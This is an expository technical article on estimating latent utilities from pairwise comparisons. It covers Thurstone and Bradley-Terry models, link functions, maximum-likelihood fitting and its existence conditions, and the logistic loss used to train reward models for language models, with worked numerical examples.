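# Learning Latent Utilities from Pairwise Comparisons: The Preference Likelihood and Its Estimation by Sampling

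## What a choice between two items says about their utilities

Learning utilities from pairwise comparisons means estimating how good each of several items is to the people who judge them, using only records of which of two items somebody chose. The items may be food samples, handwriting specimens, chess players or answers from a chatbot. Each recorded choice is a *comparison*. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method for qualities that have no natural measuring scale, such as flavour. A taster scoring a slice of roast pork has no obvious unit to use, but most tasters can say which of two slices they prefer. Bradley (1982) adds in *Paired Comparisons* that people judge tastes, smells and sounds more easily when they face few samples at a time, because the senses tire. Economists use much the same mathematics to study how people choose jobs, products and ways of travelling to work.

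Developers of language models now collect comparisons too. They use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, and then use the scores to guide the training of another model. The reward model scores answers in place of human judges, who could not read every answer the other model produces during training.

### One comparison

A person reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks A. Suppose each answer's value to this person is a number that nobody observes, called the answer's *latent utility* and written $U_A$ for A and $U_B$ for B. If the person always picks the answer with the higher utility, the choice shows that $U_A$ is larger than $U_B$, but not by how much.

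Even that conclusion is uncertain, because another reader, or the same reader on another day, might have picked B. A *random utility model* allows for this variation. In McFadden's (1976) version, from *Quantal Choice Analysis*, each utility is a mean plus a random part, and the person chooses the item with the higher utility. An item's *utility density* is the probability distribution that the model assigns to its utility, and the *spread* is the standard deviation of that distribution.

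Suppose the utilities of A and B are independent and normally distributed, with means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1.414 (the square root of 2) each. The difference $U_A - U_B$ is then also normal, with mean 1 and variance 2 + 2 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. Zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, so the difference is positive with probability 0.69. This is the *preference probability*, the model's probability that the person chooses the first item over the second.

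The calculation assumes that the person always picks the item whose utility turns out to be higher. Many models add *response noise*, which is randomness in the choice itself, so the person would sometimes pick B even with the utilities at exactly 1 for A and 0 for B. In the example, symmetric response noise would move the preference probability from 0.69 towards one half. The size of the shift depends on the link function, the curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability.

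Fitting such a model to data requires a *likelihood*, which is the probability the model gives to the choices people made, treated as a function of the model's unknown numbers. For the single choice of A, the likelihood is the preference probability, 0.69. If A's mean were 2 instead of 1, the likelihood would be 0.84, and it keeps rising as the mean increases. With only one comparison, a larger gap between the means therefore always fits better, so the comparison gives information only about the gap's direction.

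We can estimate the size of the gap when choices conflict. Suppose three people compare the answers independently, and two pick A while one picks B. If A's mean is 1, the likelihood of these choices is 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.15. It would be 0.125 if A's mean were 0, and 0.11 if it were 2. The likelihood is highest at 1 among these three values, but three choices are far too few to be strong evidence for it. If everybody always picked A, no amount of data would put an upper limit on how much better A is.

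### Averages over a density

The preference probability is also an average, and the more complicated models depend on this fact. An integral over a density averages a function of the utilities by multiplying the function's value at each possible pair of utilities by the density at that pair and adding up the results. If the function equals 1 when A's utility is higher and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability that A's utility is higher, which is 0.69 in the example.

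Here the normal distribution gives the answer directly, but many combinations of utility density and response noise have no exact formula. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, describes the usual alternative, a Monte Carlo estimate, which takes random samples from the density, evaluates the function at each one, and averages the results. Each sample of the latent quantities is a *draw*. Five draws might give A the utilities 2.3, 0.1, 1.6, −0.7 and 1.2, and give B the utilities −0.5, 1.1, 0.4, −1.9 and 0.8. A has the higher utility in four of the five (including the fourth, where both answers do badly), so the estimate is 0.8. With only five draws, it is unsurprisingly far from the true value of 0.69. But the procedure is right on average, and a few thousand draws would usually bring the estimate within a percentage point or two.

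### Thurstone, and Bradley and Terry

Fluctuating utilities entered psychology in the 1920s. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights repeatedly does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the impression an object makes varies from one occasion to the next. Each object therefore has a distribution of impressions, and he called the standard deviation of that distribution the discriminal dispersion, which is the spread in the example. On any one occasion the observer has two momentary impressions, *a* and *b*, and judges the first object to be heavier, or better, when *a* − *b* is positive. The law is used to infer the distance between two objects on a psychological scale from the proportion of judgements that favour one of them. It works for weights, but Thurstone meant it equally for things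 that have no physical quantity to measure, such as the quality of children's drawings and opinions on disputed public questions.

The A and B example is a *Thurstone model*, which is a random utility model with normally distributed utilities. Thurstone had two reservations about the model that still matter. First, an observer may not reliably register very small differences between impressions. He ignored this effect, but response noise is one way to include it. Second, the two impressions may be correlated. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, while a contrast effect makes one specimen look worse because the other looks good. Thurstone thought it safe to set the correlation to zero for complex specimens such as handwriting, and the example does the same.

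Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler-looking model in 1952. It gives each item a positive number, its worth, and the probability of choosing an item is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. There is no separate spread to estimate. The logarithm of the worth serves as the latent utility, and a logistic curve replaces Thurstone's normal curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

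When each item gets a single number, the *Bradley-Terry model* and Thurstone's usually fit data about equally well. Hamilton and colleagues report this as a general finding, and Bradley cites a comparison of the two models on judgements of typewriter carbon paper. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about which account of the chooser is correct, and even weaker evidence about where the randomness comes from.

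### Three sources of randomness behind one formula

A utility density with a spread of 1.414 can describe three quite different situations.

People may differ in how they value an item. If one reader consistently prefers short answers and another consistently prefers thorough ones, the density describes the population of readers. Thurstone extended his law to a group of judges who each compare a pair once, and noticed that this requires a stronger assumption. He could define the scale for a single observer so that impressions were normally distributed, but for a group, normality is an empirical assumption. He thought it safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

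A single person may also choose inconsistently. Thurstone started from this case, in which the density describes one reader's changing impressions. Both patterns appear in studies of commuting. According to *Utility-based Choice Theory*, commuters with identical recorded characteristics and options choose different modes of travel, and some also switch from day to day for no reason a researcher can observe.

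The modeller may also not know the utility. Every reader might agree about A and never change their mind, while the modeller has too little data to say how good A is. The density then describes the modeller's uncertainty. In Train's broader view of ignorance, a set of causes fully determines the choice, and the random part of the model represents the causes the researcher cannot observe. Differences in taste and passing moods then count as the researcher's ignorance too. Uncertainty about one fixed utility is still worth distinguishing, because more comparisons can remove it.

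With one choice per person, the data cannot distinguish people whose utilities differ from people who are inconsistent. McFadden points out that one person drawing new utilities for each choice is formally equivalent to an experimenter drawing people at random from a population with different but fixed utilities and offering each a single choice. Economists welcomed this equivalence because it let them keep Thurstone's mathematics while assuming that each consumer is consistent.

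That depends on considering only a single choice. Suppose that 1,000 people each compare A and B twice, with no response noise and no memory of their first answer. The preference probability is 0.69 under all three readings, but the expected results are very different.

| What the spread describes | Pick A twice | Switch | Pick B twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People differ, each is steady | 691 | 0 | 309 |
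| Each person draws new utilities every time | 478 | 427 | 95 |
| Everyone agrees, the modeller is unsure | all 1,000, with probability 0.69 | 0 | all 1,000, with probability 0.31 |

The meaning of a fitted spread depends on what it describes. If it describes differences between people, more comparisons will measure it more precisely but won't make it smaller, and no single item will please everyone. If it describes inconsistency, it measures how far one judgement can be trusted, and the remedy is to ask the same person several times. If it describes the modeller's uncertainty about an item, it should shrink as comparisons involving that item accumulate. A developer who mistakes disagreement for uncertainty will keep collecting comparisons to reduce a spread that won't shrink. The opposite mistake is to conclude that people disagree about an item when few of them have judged it.

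A small data set from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work, which Bradley reprints, shows the first of these confusions. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second judge chose it in 7 of 10. With the judges pooled, the test statistic for any difference between the diets is 1.07, below the 5.99 required at the 5 per cent level. The statistic for disagreement between the judges is above 8, against the same threshold. Thirty comparisons are not many, and these thresholds are approximations for larger samples. But the pooled worths imply a probability of 0.43 that a judge prefers the first diet to the third, while the separate fits give 0.10 for one judge and 0.76 for the other. The pooled probability is near one half even though both judges could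 tell the diets apart.

Most real data mix the sources, and the mixture can change with the pair. In McFadden's example of a bicycle and a pony, a lasting taste for machines or for animals decides the choice, so people differ from one another but each person chooses fairly consistently. When the choice is between two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, the big differences in taste cancel out, and the small randomness that remains decides it.

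A model with independent utilities cannot reproduce that cancellation. For example, two chatbot answers might be identical except that one corrects a slip in the other, which raises its mean utility by 0.2. If the utilities are independent and each has a spread of 1.414, the probability that the corrected answer is preferred is only 0.54. If the utilities instead have a correlation of 0.99, because any reader who likes one version will like the other, the probability is 0.84 with the same means and spreads.

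## Choosing the noise model and fitting one utility per item

The simplest models give each item one fixed utility and treat all variation in people's choices as response noise, whatever its source. The preference probability is then a short formula, and the only modelling decision left is the noise distribution.

### From the noise to the link function

Call the two fixed utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$. When choosing, a person adds a random error to each of them, $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, and picks the item with the higher total. A wins if $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is less than the difference $d = u_A - u_B$, so

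$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = F(d),$$

where $F(d)$ is the probability that the difference between the two errors falls below $d$. This $F$ is the link function. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, use a property that all these models share: one of the two items has to win, so $F(d) + F(-d) = 1$, and two equally good items each win half the time.

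The logistic curve comes from Gumbel noise. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, which statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. With a scale of 1, a Gumbel error falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose A's error is $x$. Then B loses if its own error is below $x + d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+d)})$. Averaging this over the Gumbel density of $x$, and substituting $t = e^{-x}$, gives

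$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t e^{-d}}\, e^{-t}\, dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

If both errors have scale $s$, the result is $1/(1+e^{-d/s})$, usually written $\sigma(d/s)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) still models people who label chatbot answers this way, with a Gumbel error on each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead treats scores as random variables and recovers Bradley-Terry as the special case where the difference between two scores is logistic with scale 1.

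The case for Gumbel noise is mostly mathematical convenience, and the results behind it were derived without measuring anyone's errors. Train (2003), in *Logit*, recounts that the logit formula came before its link to Gumbel noise. Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is on offer. Marschak showed a year later that the axiom is consistent with people maximising a utility. Marley then found that Gumbel noise produces the formula, and McFadden proved in 1974 that the formula also implies Gumbel noise.

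Normal noise gives the probit curve. If each error has standard deviation $s$, their difference is normal with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and the preference probability is $\Phi(d/(s\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. With $d = 1$ and $s = 1.414$, this is $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$, as in the Thurstone example. $\Phi$ is itself an integral, but every statistics library computes it accurately.

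For exponential noise with mean $s$, the easiest calculation is the chance that the better item loses. Take $d \geq 0$. B can win only if its error exceeds $d$, which happens with probability $e^{-d/s}$. An exponential variable has no memory, so the excess over $d$ is again exponential with mean $s$, and it beats A's error half the time. Therefore

$$F(d) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d/s} \quad (d \ge 0), \qquad F(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{d/s} \quad (d < 0).$$

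This is the Laplace cumulative distribution function. Exponential errors are always positive, but only their difference affects the comparison, and that difference is symmetric.

In all three formulas the noise scale $s$ divides the utility difference. Under the logistic link, a difference of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.98 if $s$ is 0.25, 0.73 if $s$ is 1, and 0.56 if $s$ is 4. The probability of preferring the item with higher utility approaches 1 as $s$ shrinks towards zero and 0.5 as $s$ grows. Multiplying $s$ and all the utilities by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so modellers normally fix $s$ at 1 and estimate only the utilities.

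### What a contradictory label costs

The logistic and probit curves are nearly identical in the middle. If we divide the difference by 1.702 before applying the normal curve, the two never differ by more than one percentage point. They differ in the tails, which determine how much influence a single wrong label has.

Maximum likelihood penalizes each label by the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the model, measured in nats. Suppose the fitted utilities put A ahead of B by 10 and somebody picks B, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The logistic model gives that choice a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the penalty is 10 nats. The matched probit gives it a probability of roughly 1 in 500 million, so the penalty is about 20 nats.

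| Fitted difference | Logistic | Matched probit | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 72.4 | 3.0 |

The negative log-likelihood of a label that contradicts the fitted utilities grows in proportion to the utility difference under the logistic link and roughly with its square under the probit. Under the Laplace link with a scale of 1, it is 0.7 nats plus the difference, so it also grows linearly. A probit fit will therefore distort many other utilities to make one careless label more probable, and I'd avoid it for data with such labels unless something else handles them.

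The model in the last column of the table does handle it. It assumes that with probability 0.1 the person ignores the items and answers at random, so the preference probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss on a single label is at most $-\log 0.05$, which is 3.0 nats. A 5 per cent chance of recording the opposite of the intended answer gives the same formula.

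Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this term when they trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They reasoned that raters make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better. That is plausible for raters who spend three to five seconds on each judgement. The paper's ablation experiments, which remove parts of the method one at a time, never remove this term, so they do not show how much it helped. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues do not explain why they set the share of random answers at 10 per cent. Its own version fits that share as another parameter and uses cross-validation to check the result.

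Which errors to expect is still an open question. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests two kinds of error in graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". In the first, annotators occasionally give an arbitrary grade because they are tired or have misunderstood, much like Christiano's random answers. In the second, they misjudge the strength of their preference and choose a grade one step too high or too low. A constant chance of a random answer describes only the first kind. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reviews more detailed methods, which estimate how often each true label turns into each recorded one, and calls them brittle for reward models because these rates are hard to estimate for high-dimensional inputs.

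### The likelihood, its gradient and a small fit

Number the comparisons $n = 1, 2, \ldots$ and let $y_n$ be 1 if the person chose the first item and 0 if they chose the second. With $P_n$ for the preference probability, and assuming that people make their choices independently, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(u) = \sum_n \big[\, y_n \log P_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-P_n) \,\big].$$

Under the logistic link, the log-likelihood's gradient is simple. The derivative of $\log \sigma(d)$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $\log \sigma(-d)$ is $-\sigma(d)$. Comparison $n$ therefore adds $y_n - P_n$, the label minus the predicted probability, to the gradient for the first item's utility and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for the second item's. This amount never exceeds 1 in magnitude. If the model gives the first item a 0.9 probability of winning, a win adds 0.1 to that item's gradient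 and a loss subtracts 0.9.

Other links multiply $y_n - P_n$ by the slope of the link divided by $P_n(1-P_n)$, a factor that equals 1 for the logistic. For the matched probit, the factor is about 3.5 when a label contradicts a utility difference of 10. If the model includes 10 per cent random answers, the contribution is below 0.001, so a label that contradicts such a large difference has practically no effect on the fit.

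The logistic gradient, summed over all of an item's comparisons, is zero when the item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Fitting the model therefore means finding utilities that reproduce every item's win total.

Take three items. A beats B in 7 comparisons out of 10, B beats C in 7 out of 10, and A beats C in 8 out of 10. A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. Set B's utility to 0. The results are symmetric around B, so A and C lie at equal distances $\delta$ above and below it, and A's 15 wins require

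$$10\,\sigma(\delta) + 10\,\sigma(2\delta) = 15.$$

Gradient ascent converges quickly. If all utilities start at 0, A's expected number of wins is 10, so its gradient is 5. With a step size of 0.1, A's utility moves to 0.50, then 0.65, 0.71 and 0.73, and settles at 0.756. C's utility is the negative of A's throughout. The fitted probabilities are 0.68 that A beats B, 0.68 that B beats C and 0.82 that A beats C.

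None of these matches the observed 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 exactly, because the model has only two free differences with which to fit three proportions. Taken alone, 7 wins out of 10 imply a difference of $\log(7/3) = 0.85$. Two such steps would put A 1.69 above C, whereas 8 wins out of 10 imply only 1.39. The fitted difference between A and C is 1.51.

Switching the link barely changes the predictions. The probit also predicts 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82, and the Laplace link gives 0.69, 0.69 and 0.81. Thirty comparisons are too few to distinguish curves that close, and they barely separate the items. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak gives a standard error of about 0.57 for the utility difference of 0.756 between A and B. The standard error would be larger without the comparisons involving C, which also carry some information about how A and B compare. *Bradley-Terry model under general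 comparison graphs* (2026) studies this effect for large sets of items, where accuracy depends on how well information can travel through the network of compared pairs.

### When the likelihood has a maximum

Gradient ascent worked in the example because the log-likelihood had a single peak, but this isn't true for every noise model or data set. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) consider separately whether the log-likelihood could have several peaks and whether it has any peak at all.

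The paper's first theorem shows that the log-likelihood is concave in the utilities if each item's noise has a fixed density whose logarithm is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Any local maximum is then a global maximum. The proof expresses "A beats B" as an inequality that is jointly linear in the utilities and errors, then uses the fact that integrating the errors out of a log-concave function leaves it log-concave. Normal, Gumbel and exponential noise all qualify. The paper's introduction also lists the Cauchy distribution, apparently by mistake. The theorem does not cover it, because the logarithm of a Cauchy density curves upwards beyond one scale unit from the centre.

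The random-answer term also removes concavity. With that term, the logarithm of the preference probability levels off at $\log 0.05$ when the difference is very negative, and a function that rises from a lower limit cannot be concave everywhere. The term protects against wrong labels, but a fit may stop at a local maximum that treats some correct labels as random.

The second theorem gives the condition for the peak to exist. However the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. With one utility fixed at zero, the set of best-fitting utilities is bounded if and only if the data meet this condition. Ford had proved in 1957 that under the logistic link the same condition makes the maximum unique as well as finite. The condition is easier to check by computer in an equivalent form, where each comparison is an arrow from winner to loser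 and the arrows must lead from every item to every other.

The 30 comparisons in the example show why the condition is sufficient. With all utilities equal, each comparison has probability one half, so the total negative log-likelihood is $30 \log 2$, or 20.8 nats. The best fit cannot exceed that total. B beat A at least once, and if A's lead were larger than 20.8, that one label would contribute more than 20.8 nats. Every observed win therefore limits the loser's lead over the winner. If arrows lead from every item to every other, adding these limits along a path bounds every utility difference in both directions. Uniqueness also requires the log-likelihood to be strictly concave. *ChoiceRank* (2016), which fits a related model to traffic between web pages, proves both parts.

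Strict concavity fails under the Laplace link, so the best fit can be bounded but not unique. Suppose A beats B three times, B beats C once and C beats A once. These results form a cycle, which satisfies the condition. The best Laplace fit puts A above B by $\log 2$, or 0.69, but C can be anywhere between them. Moving C up within that range raises the log-probability of its win over A and lowers that of its loss to B by the same amount. The logistic fit puts C at the midpoint.

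The simplest failure occurs when an item is undefeated. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, its predicted wins would always fall short of 20, so the gradient for A would stay positive however high its utility climbed. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the optimum in this case as an infinite score. Software still reports a finite number, which depends on when it stops. If A beats B in 10 comparisons out of 10, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 puts the difference near 7.6 after a thousand steps and near 14.5 after a million.

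The fit can also fail, less obviously, when one group of items wins every comparison against another. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D, but A and B win every comparison against C and D. No item is undefeated, yet the fitted utility gap between the two pairs grows without limit. If there were no comparisons across the pairs, the likelihood would be flat in that direction, so any gap would fit equally well.

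Nobody can check the condition before the results are in. The 2021 paper and the earlier work it extends therefore study when it will probably hold, which is roughly when the utilities are not too far apart and the comparisons are not too few. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for links beyond the logistic, showing that with enough items a unique maximum exists under a mild condition on which pairs people compare. For a small data set, the usual remedy is a penalty on the squared utilities. It makes the objective strictly concave under any of the three links and guarantees a finite estimate, but the size of the penalty determines the utility of an undefeated item.

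The condition also needs adjusting when the model includes random answers. Suppose A beats B 97 times out of 100. The logistic model fits a finite utility difference of 3.5. If the model instead assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, the preference probability cannot exceed 0.95. The observed rate of 0.97 is above that limit, so the fitted difference grows without bound, even though B won three times.

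### From a table of utilities to a reward model

The methods so far use a table with one utility for each item. Such a table is nearly useless for chatbot answers. It cannot score an answer that nobody has compared, and most answers appear in only one comparison, so almost every winner is undefeated. Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network $r_\theta(x, y)$, which scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ using the same parameters $\theta$ for all prompts and answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a typical design, which adds one layer to a language model with 70 billion parameters. This layer turns the model's internal representation at the end of the answer into a single number.

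Substituting the network's scores for the utilities in the logistic log-likelihood, and reversing the sign, gives the standard reward-model loss. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big).$$

Training minimises the average loss over the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this derivation from Bradley-Terry as canonical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that using the model does not imply that human values are really scalar or logistic.

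The gradient is still the label minus the predicted probability. Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with strength $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the network assigned to the recorded choice, so a pair it already predicts at 0.99 has almost no effect on the scores.

Replacing the table with a network removes two guarantees. First, the loss is convex in the scores but not in the network's parameters, so different training runs can reach different solutions. Second, the problem of infinite utilities returns in another form. If a network ranks every training pair as labelled, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. For example, doubling a score difference of 1 reduces that pair's loss from 0.31 to 0.13. A network large enough to memorise its data therefore has no finite optimum, and training keeps pushing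 its predicted probabilities for the labels towards 1, even though some of those labels are certainly wrong.

Developers deal with this by limiting how closely the network fits the training data. Christiano and colleagues adjusted a penalty on the parameters to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training. The size of a score difference therefore partly reflects the training schedule, so I would trust a reward model's ranking of two answers more than a 99 per cent probability computed from their scores.

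### Soft labels

Collecting several opinions on each pair is a more direct remedy. Suppose ten annotators compare the same two answers and seven prefer the first. A majority vote records a plain win and discards the disagreement. A soft label keeps it, as the number $\mu = 0.7$, and the loss becomes

$$-\mu \log P - (1-\mu)\log(1-P).$$

This loss is lowest at $P = \mu$, so the score difference has a finite target of $\log(7/3) = 0.85$, whereas the majority label would push it towards infinity. Ten separate comparisons would give the same loss multiplied by ten, so averaging requires no change to the theory. The factor of ten still matters when the number of annotators varies between pairs, because averaging gives a pair with two opinions the same weight as a pair with fifty.

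Christiano and colleagues already wrote their loss in this form, although they had only one opinion per pair. They set $\mu$ to 0.5 when a rater called two clips equally good, and dropped the pair when the rater could not compare them.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reads the preference probability as the share of a population that prefers the first answer, with each annotator's label as one random draw from that population. Under this reading, a score fitted to soft labels is not the annotators' average utility, because a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one once its probability is close to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives each annotator their own logistic curve and trains on the average of their probabilities. Suppose one annotator's utility difference is 4 and another's is −1. Their preference probabilities are 0.98 and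 0.27, which average to 0.63. That average corresponds to a score difference of 0.51, while the average of their utility differences is 1.5.

Most data sets have only one label per pair. A simple substitute is label smoothing, which replaces every label of 1 with about 0.9, giving every score difference a target of $\log 9$, or 2.2. *GRAM* (2025) uses a version of it for a generative reward model, a language model that produces its judgement as text. Accuracy rose from 68.4 to 70.6 per cent on one test and from 82.1 to 83.6 on another, and was best with a smoothing value near 0.1. Smoothing resembles the random-answer term, but it stops the scores of a pair with an uncontradicted label from separating past 2.2, whereas the random-answer term lets them separate without limit.

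*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) softens the labels during training. After each pass through the data, it moves every label towards the network's current prediction. The network learns quickly about common kinds of answer, so its predictions for them reach the recorded labels before the labels have moved far. For rare kinds, the prediction stays near one half and the label drifts towards it, so a possibly mistaken label gradually loses its influence. A correct label for a rare kind of answer may lose its influence in the same way.

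### Rankings

Annotators sometimes rank four or five answers instead of comparing two. Gumbel noise has a closed form here too, the *Plackett-Luce model*. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, describe it as a series of choices in which the person picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three items,

$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}} \times \frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}}.$$

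With the utilities fitted earlier (0.756, 0 and −0.756), the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.59 × 0.68, or 0.40. A common shortcut breaks the ranking into its three pairs and multiplies their preference probabilities, which gives 0.38. The results are close, but the shortcut wrongly treats the three pairs as independent evidence, even though somebody who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

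The log-likelihood remains concave, and the condition on splits still applies, with "ranked above" in place of "beat". Negahban and colleagues show that when each person ranks $k$ items, the number of people needed falls by roughly a factor of $k$.

Rankings can reveal features of the noise that pairwise comparisons can't. If we flip the Gumbel distribution so that its long tail points left, every pairwise preference probability stays the same, because the difference between two flipped errors is still logistic. But the person now behaves as if eliminating the worst item first. With the same utilities, the order B, A, C has a probability of 0.23 under ordinary Gumbel noise and 0.19 under the flipped version. This may be part of the reason why the choice of noise mattered more in Azari Soufiani and colleagues' results than it usually does for pairs. On rankings of sushi and of election candidates,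 normal noise fitted better than Plackett-Luce unless the data set was small. Ranking probabilities under normal noise have no closed form, so they had to fit the model by sampling, using Monte Carlo EM.

### What reward-model developers use now

The logistic loss remains the default. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, call it the typical first stage of training from human feedback, and Driss and colleagues use it unchanged. The alternatives mostly try to use information about how strong a preference is. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, set out the two main ones. In the margin loss, the preferred answer has to win by some amount $m$:

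$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-) - m\big).$$

The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$, which has the same effect as repeating a strong preference $m$ times in the data. In the margin version, the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to less than 1, so it is not quite a model of a choice between two items. One can read the remainder as the probability of having no clear preference.

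The evidence on whether these changes help is mixed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the scaled loss, citing earlier results in which that loss outperformed both the plain and margin versions. Chittepu and colleagues ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger and derive the margins from the answers. They tested this with direct preference optimisation, which applies the logistic loss to the language model without a separate reward model. One variant beat the nearest baseline by about 8 percentage points in predicting held-out preferences, but it gained on weak preferences and lost on strong ones. Its models also wrote worse text than those of a less accurate variant, so predicting more labels correctly evidently does not always mean learning the more important differences.

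Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, doubt that the loss is the bottleneck. They compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base, and the one trained with the ordinary loss had the best average over seven benchmarks. They acknowledge that the comparison covers only one family of models, and the margin over one variant was just 71.2 to 71.0. They focused on improving the data, using people and language models together to check a pool of 40 million comparisons and keep 26 million. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, trained with only the ordinary loss, outscored every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks.

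Driss and colleagues also keep the loss function, but they learn how much weight to give each comparison. Their training set has about 155,000 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. They choose the weights so that the trained model does well on a small, carefully labelled set of science, mathematics and programming questions. Weighting reduced the loss on unseen questions of that kind by 15 per cent, from about 0.68 to 0.578. Always predicting one half gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little that transferred to these questions. I find this more persuasive than the arguments over margins, because the gain is large and the formula did not change. However, the network has only half a billion parameters, and bad labels may harm larger ones less.

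Many of the labels now come from language models instead of people. Melikidze and colleagues use a large language model as the judge throughout, and Driss and colleagues mix human labels with labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The response noise in the fitted model then describes the judge's errors as well as people's, which may behave differently. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same pair makes no random errors for a link function to describe. Its errors are systematic, so asking it again will not average them out.

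## Where the integral comes from and when it can be avoided

A utility density for each item can show that readers disagree about an answer, or that hardly anyone has judged it, which a single number cannot. If the model uses these densities and keeps the response noise, the preference probability becomes the link function averaged over every pair of values the two utilities might take. For most combinations of density and noise, this average has no exact formula, but a computer can often calculate it to many digits with a few dozen function evaluations.

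### From two densities to one integral

Call the utility densities $f_A$ and $f_B$. If the utilities happen to be $a$ and $b$, the person picks A with probability $F(a-b)$, where $F$ is the link function. With independent utilities, the preference probability is therefore

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \iint F(a-b)\, f_A(a)\, f_B(b)\, da\, db.$$

The link depends only on the difference $d = a - b$, so it is enough to know how often each difference occurs. Substituting $a = b + d$ gives the density of the difference, and the double integral becomes a single one:

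$$g(d) = \int f_A(b+d)\, f_B(b)\, db, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int F(d)\, g(d)\, dd.$$

The reduction saves work only if $g$ is known. For independent normal utilities, $g$ is normal with mean $\mu = \mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $v = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this reduction for a network that gives each chatbot answer a mean and a spread instead of a single score.

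Without response noise, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and A wins exactly when B's utility is the lower one. If $H_B(a)$ is the probability that B's utility falls below $a$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int f_A(a)\, H_B(a)\, da,$$

which is one item's density times the other's cumulative distribution.

Response noise is added to the utilities, so A wins when $D + E$ is positive, where $D$ is the difference in utility and $E$ is the difference between the two errors. The integral has a closed form when the cumulative distribution function of $D + E$ is a standard one. Giving a fixed share of answers at random doesn't make the calculation harder. If 10% of answers are random, for example, $P$ becomes $0.9P + 0.05$.

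### Normal utilities with an exact answer

Suppose each error is normal with standard deviation $s$, which is the probit model. Then $D$ and $E$ are both normal, and so is their sum:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2s^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) proves the underlying identity in three lines. The normal cumulative distribution function at a point is the probability that an independent normal variable falls below that point, so averaging the function over a normal density gives the probability that one normal variable falls below another.

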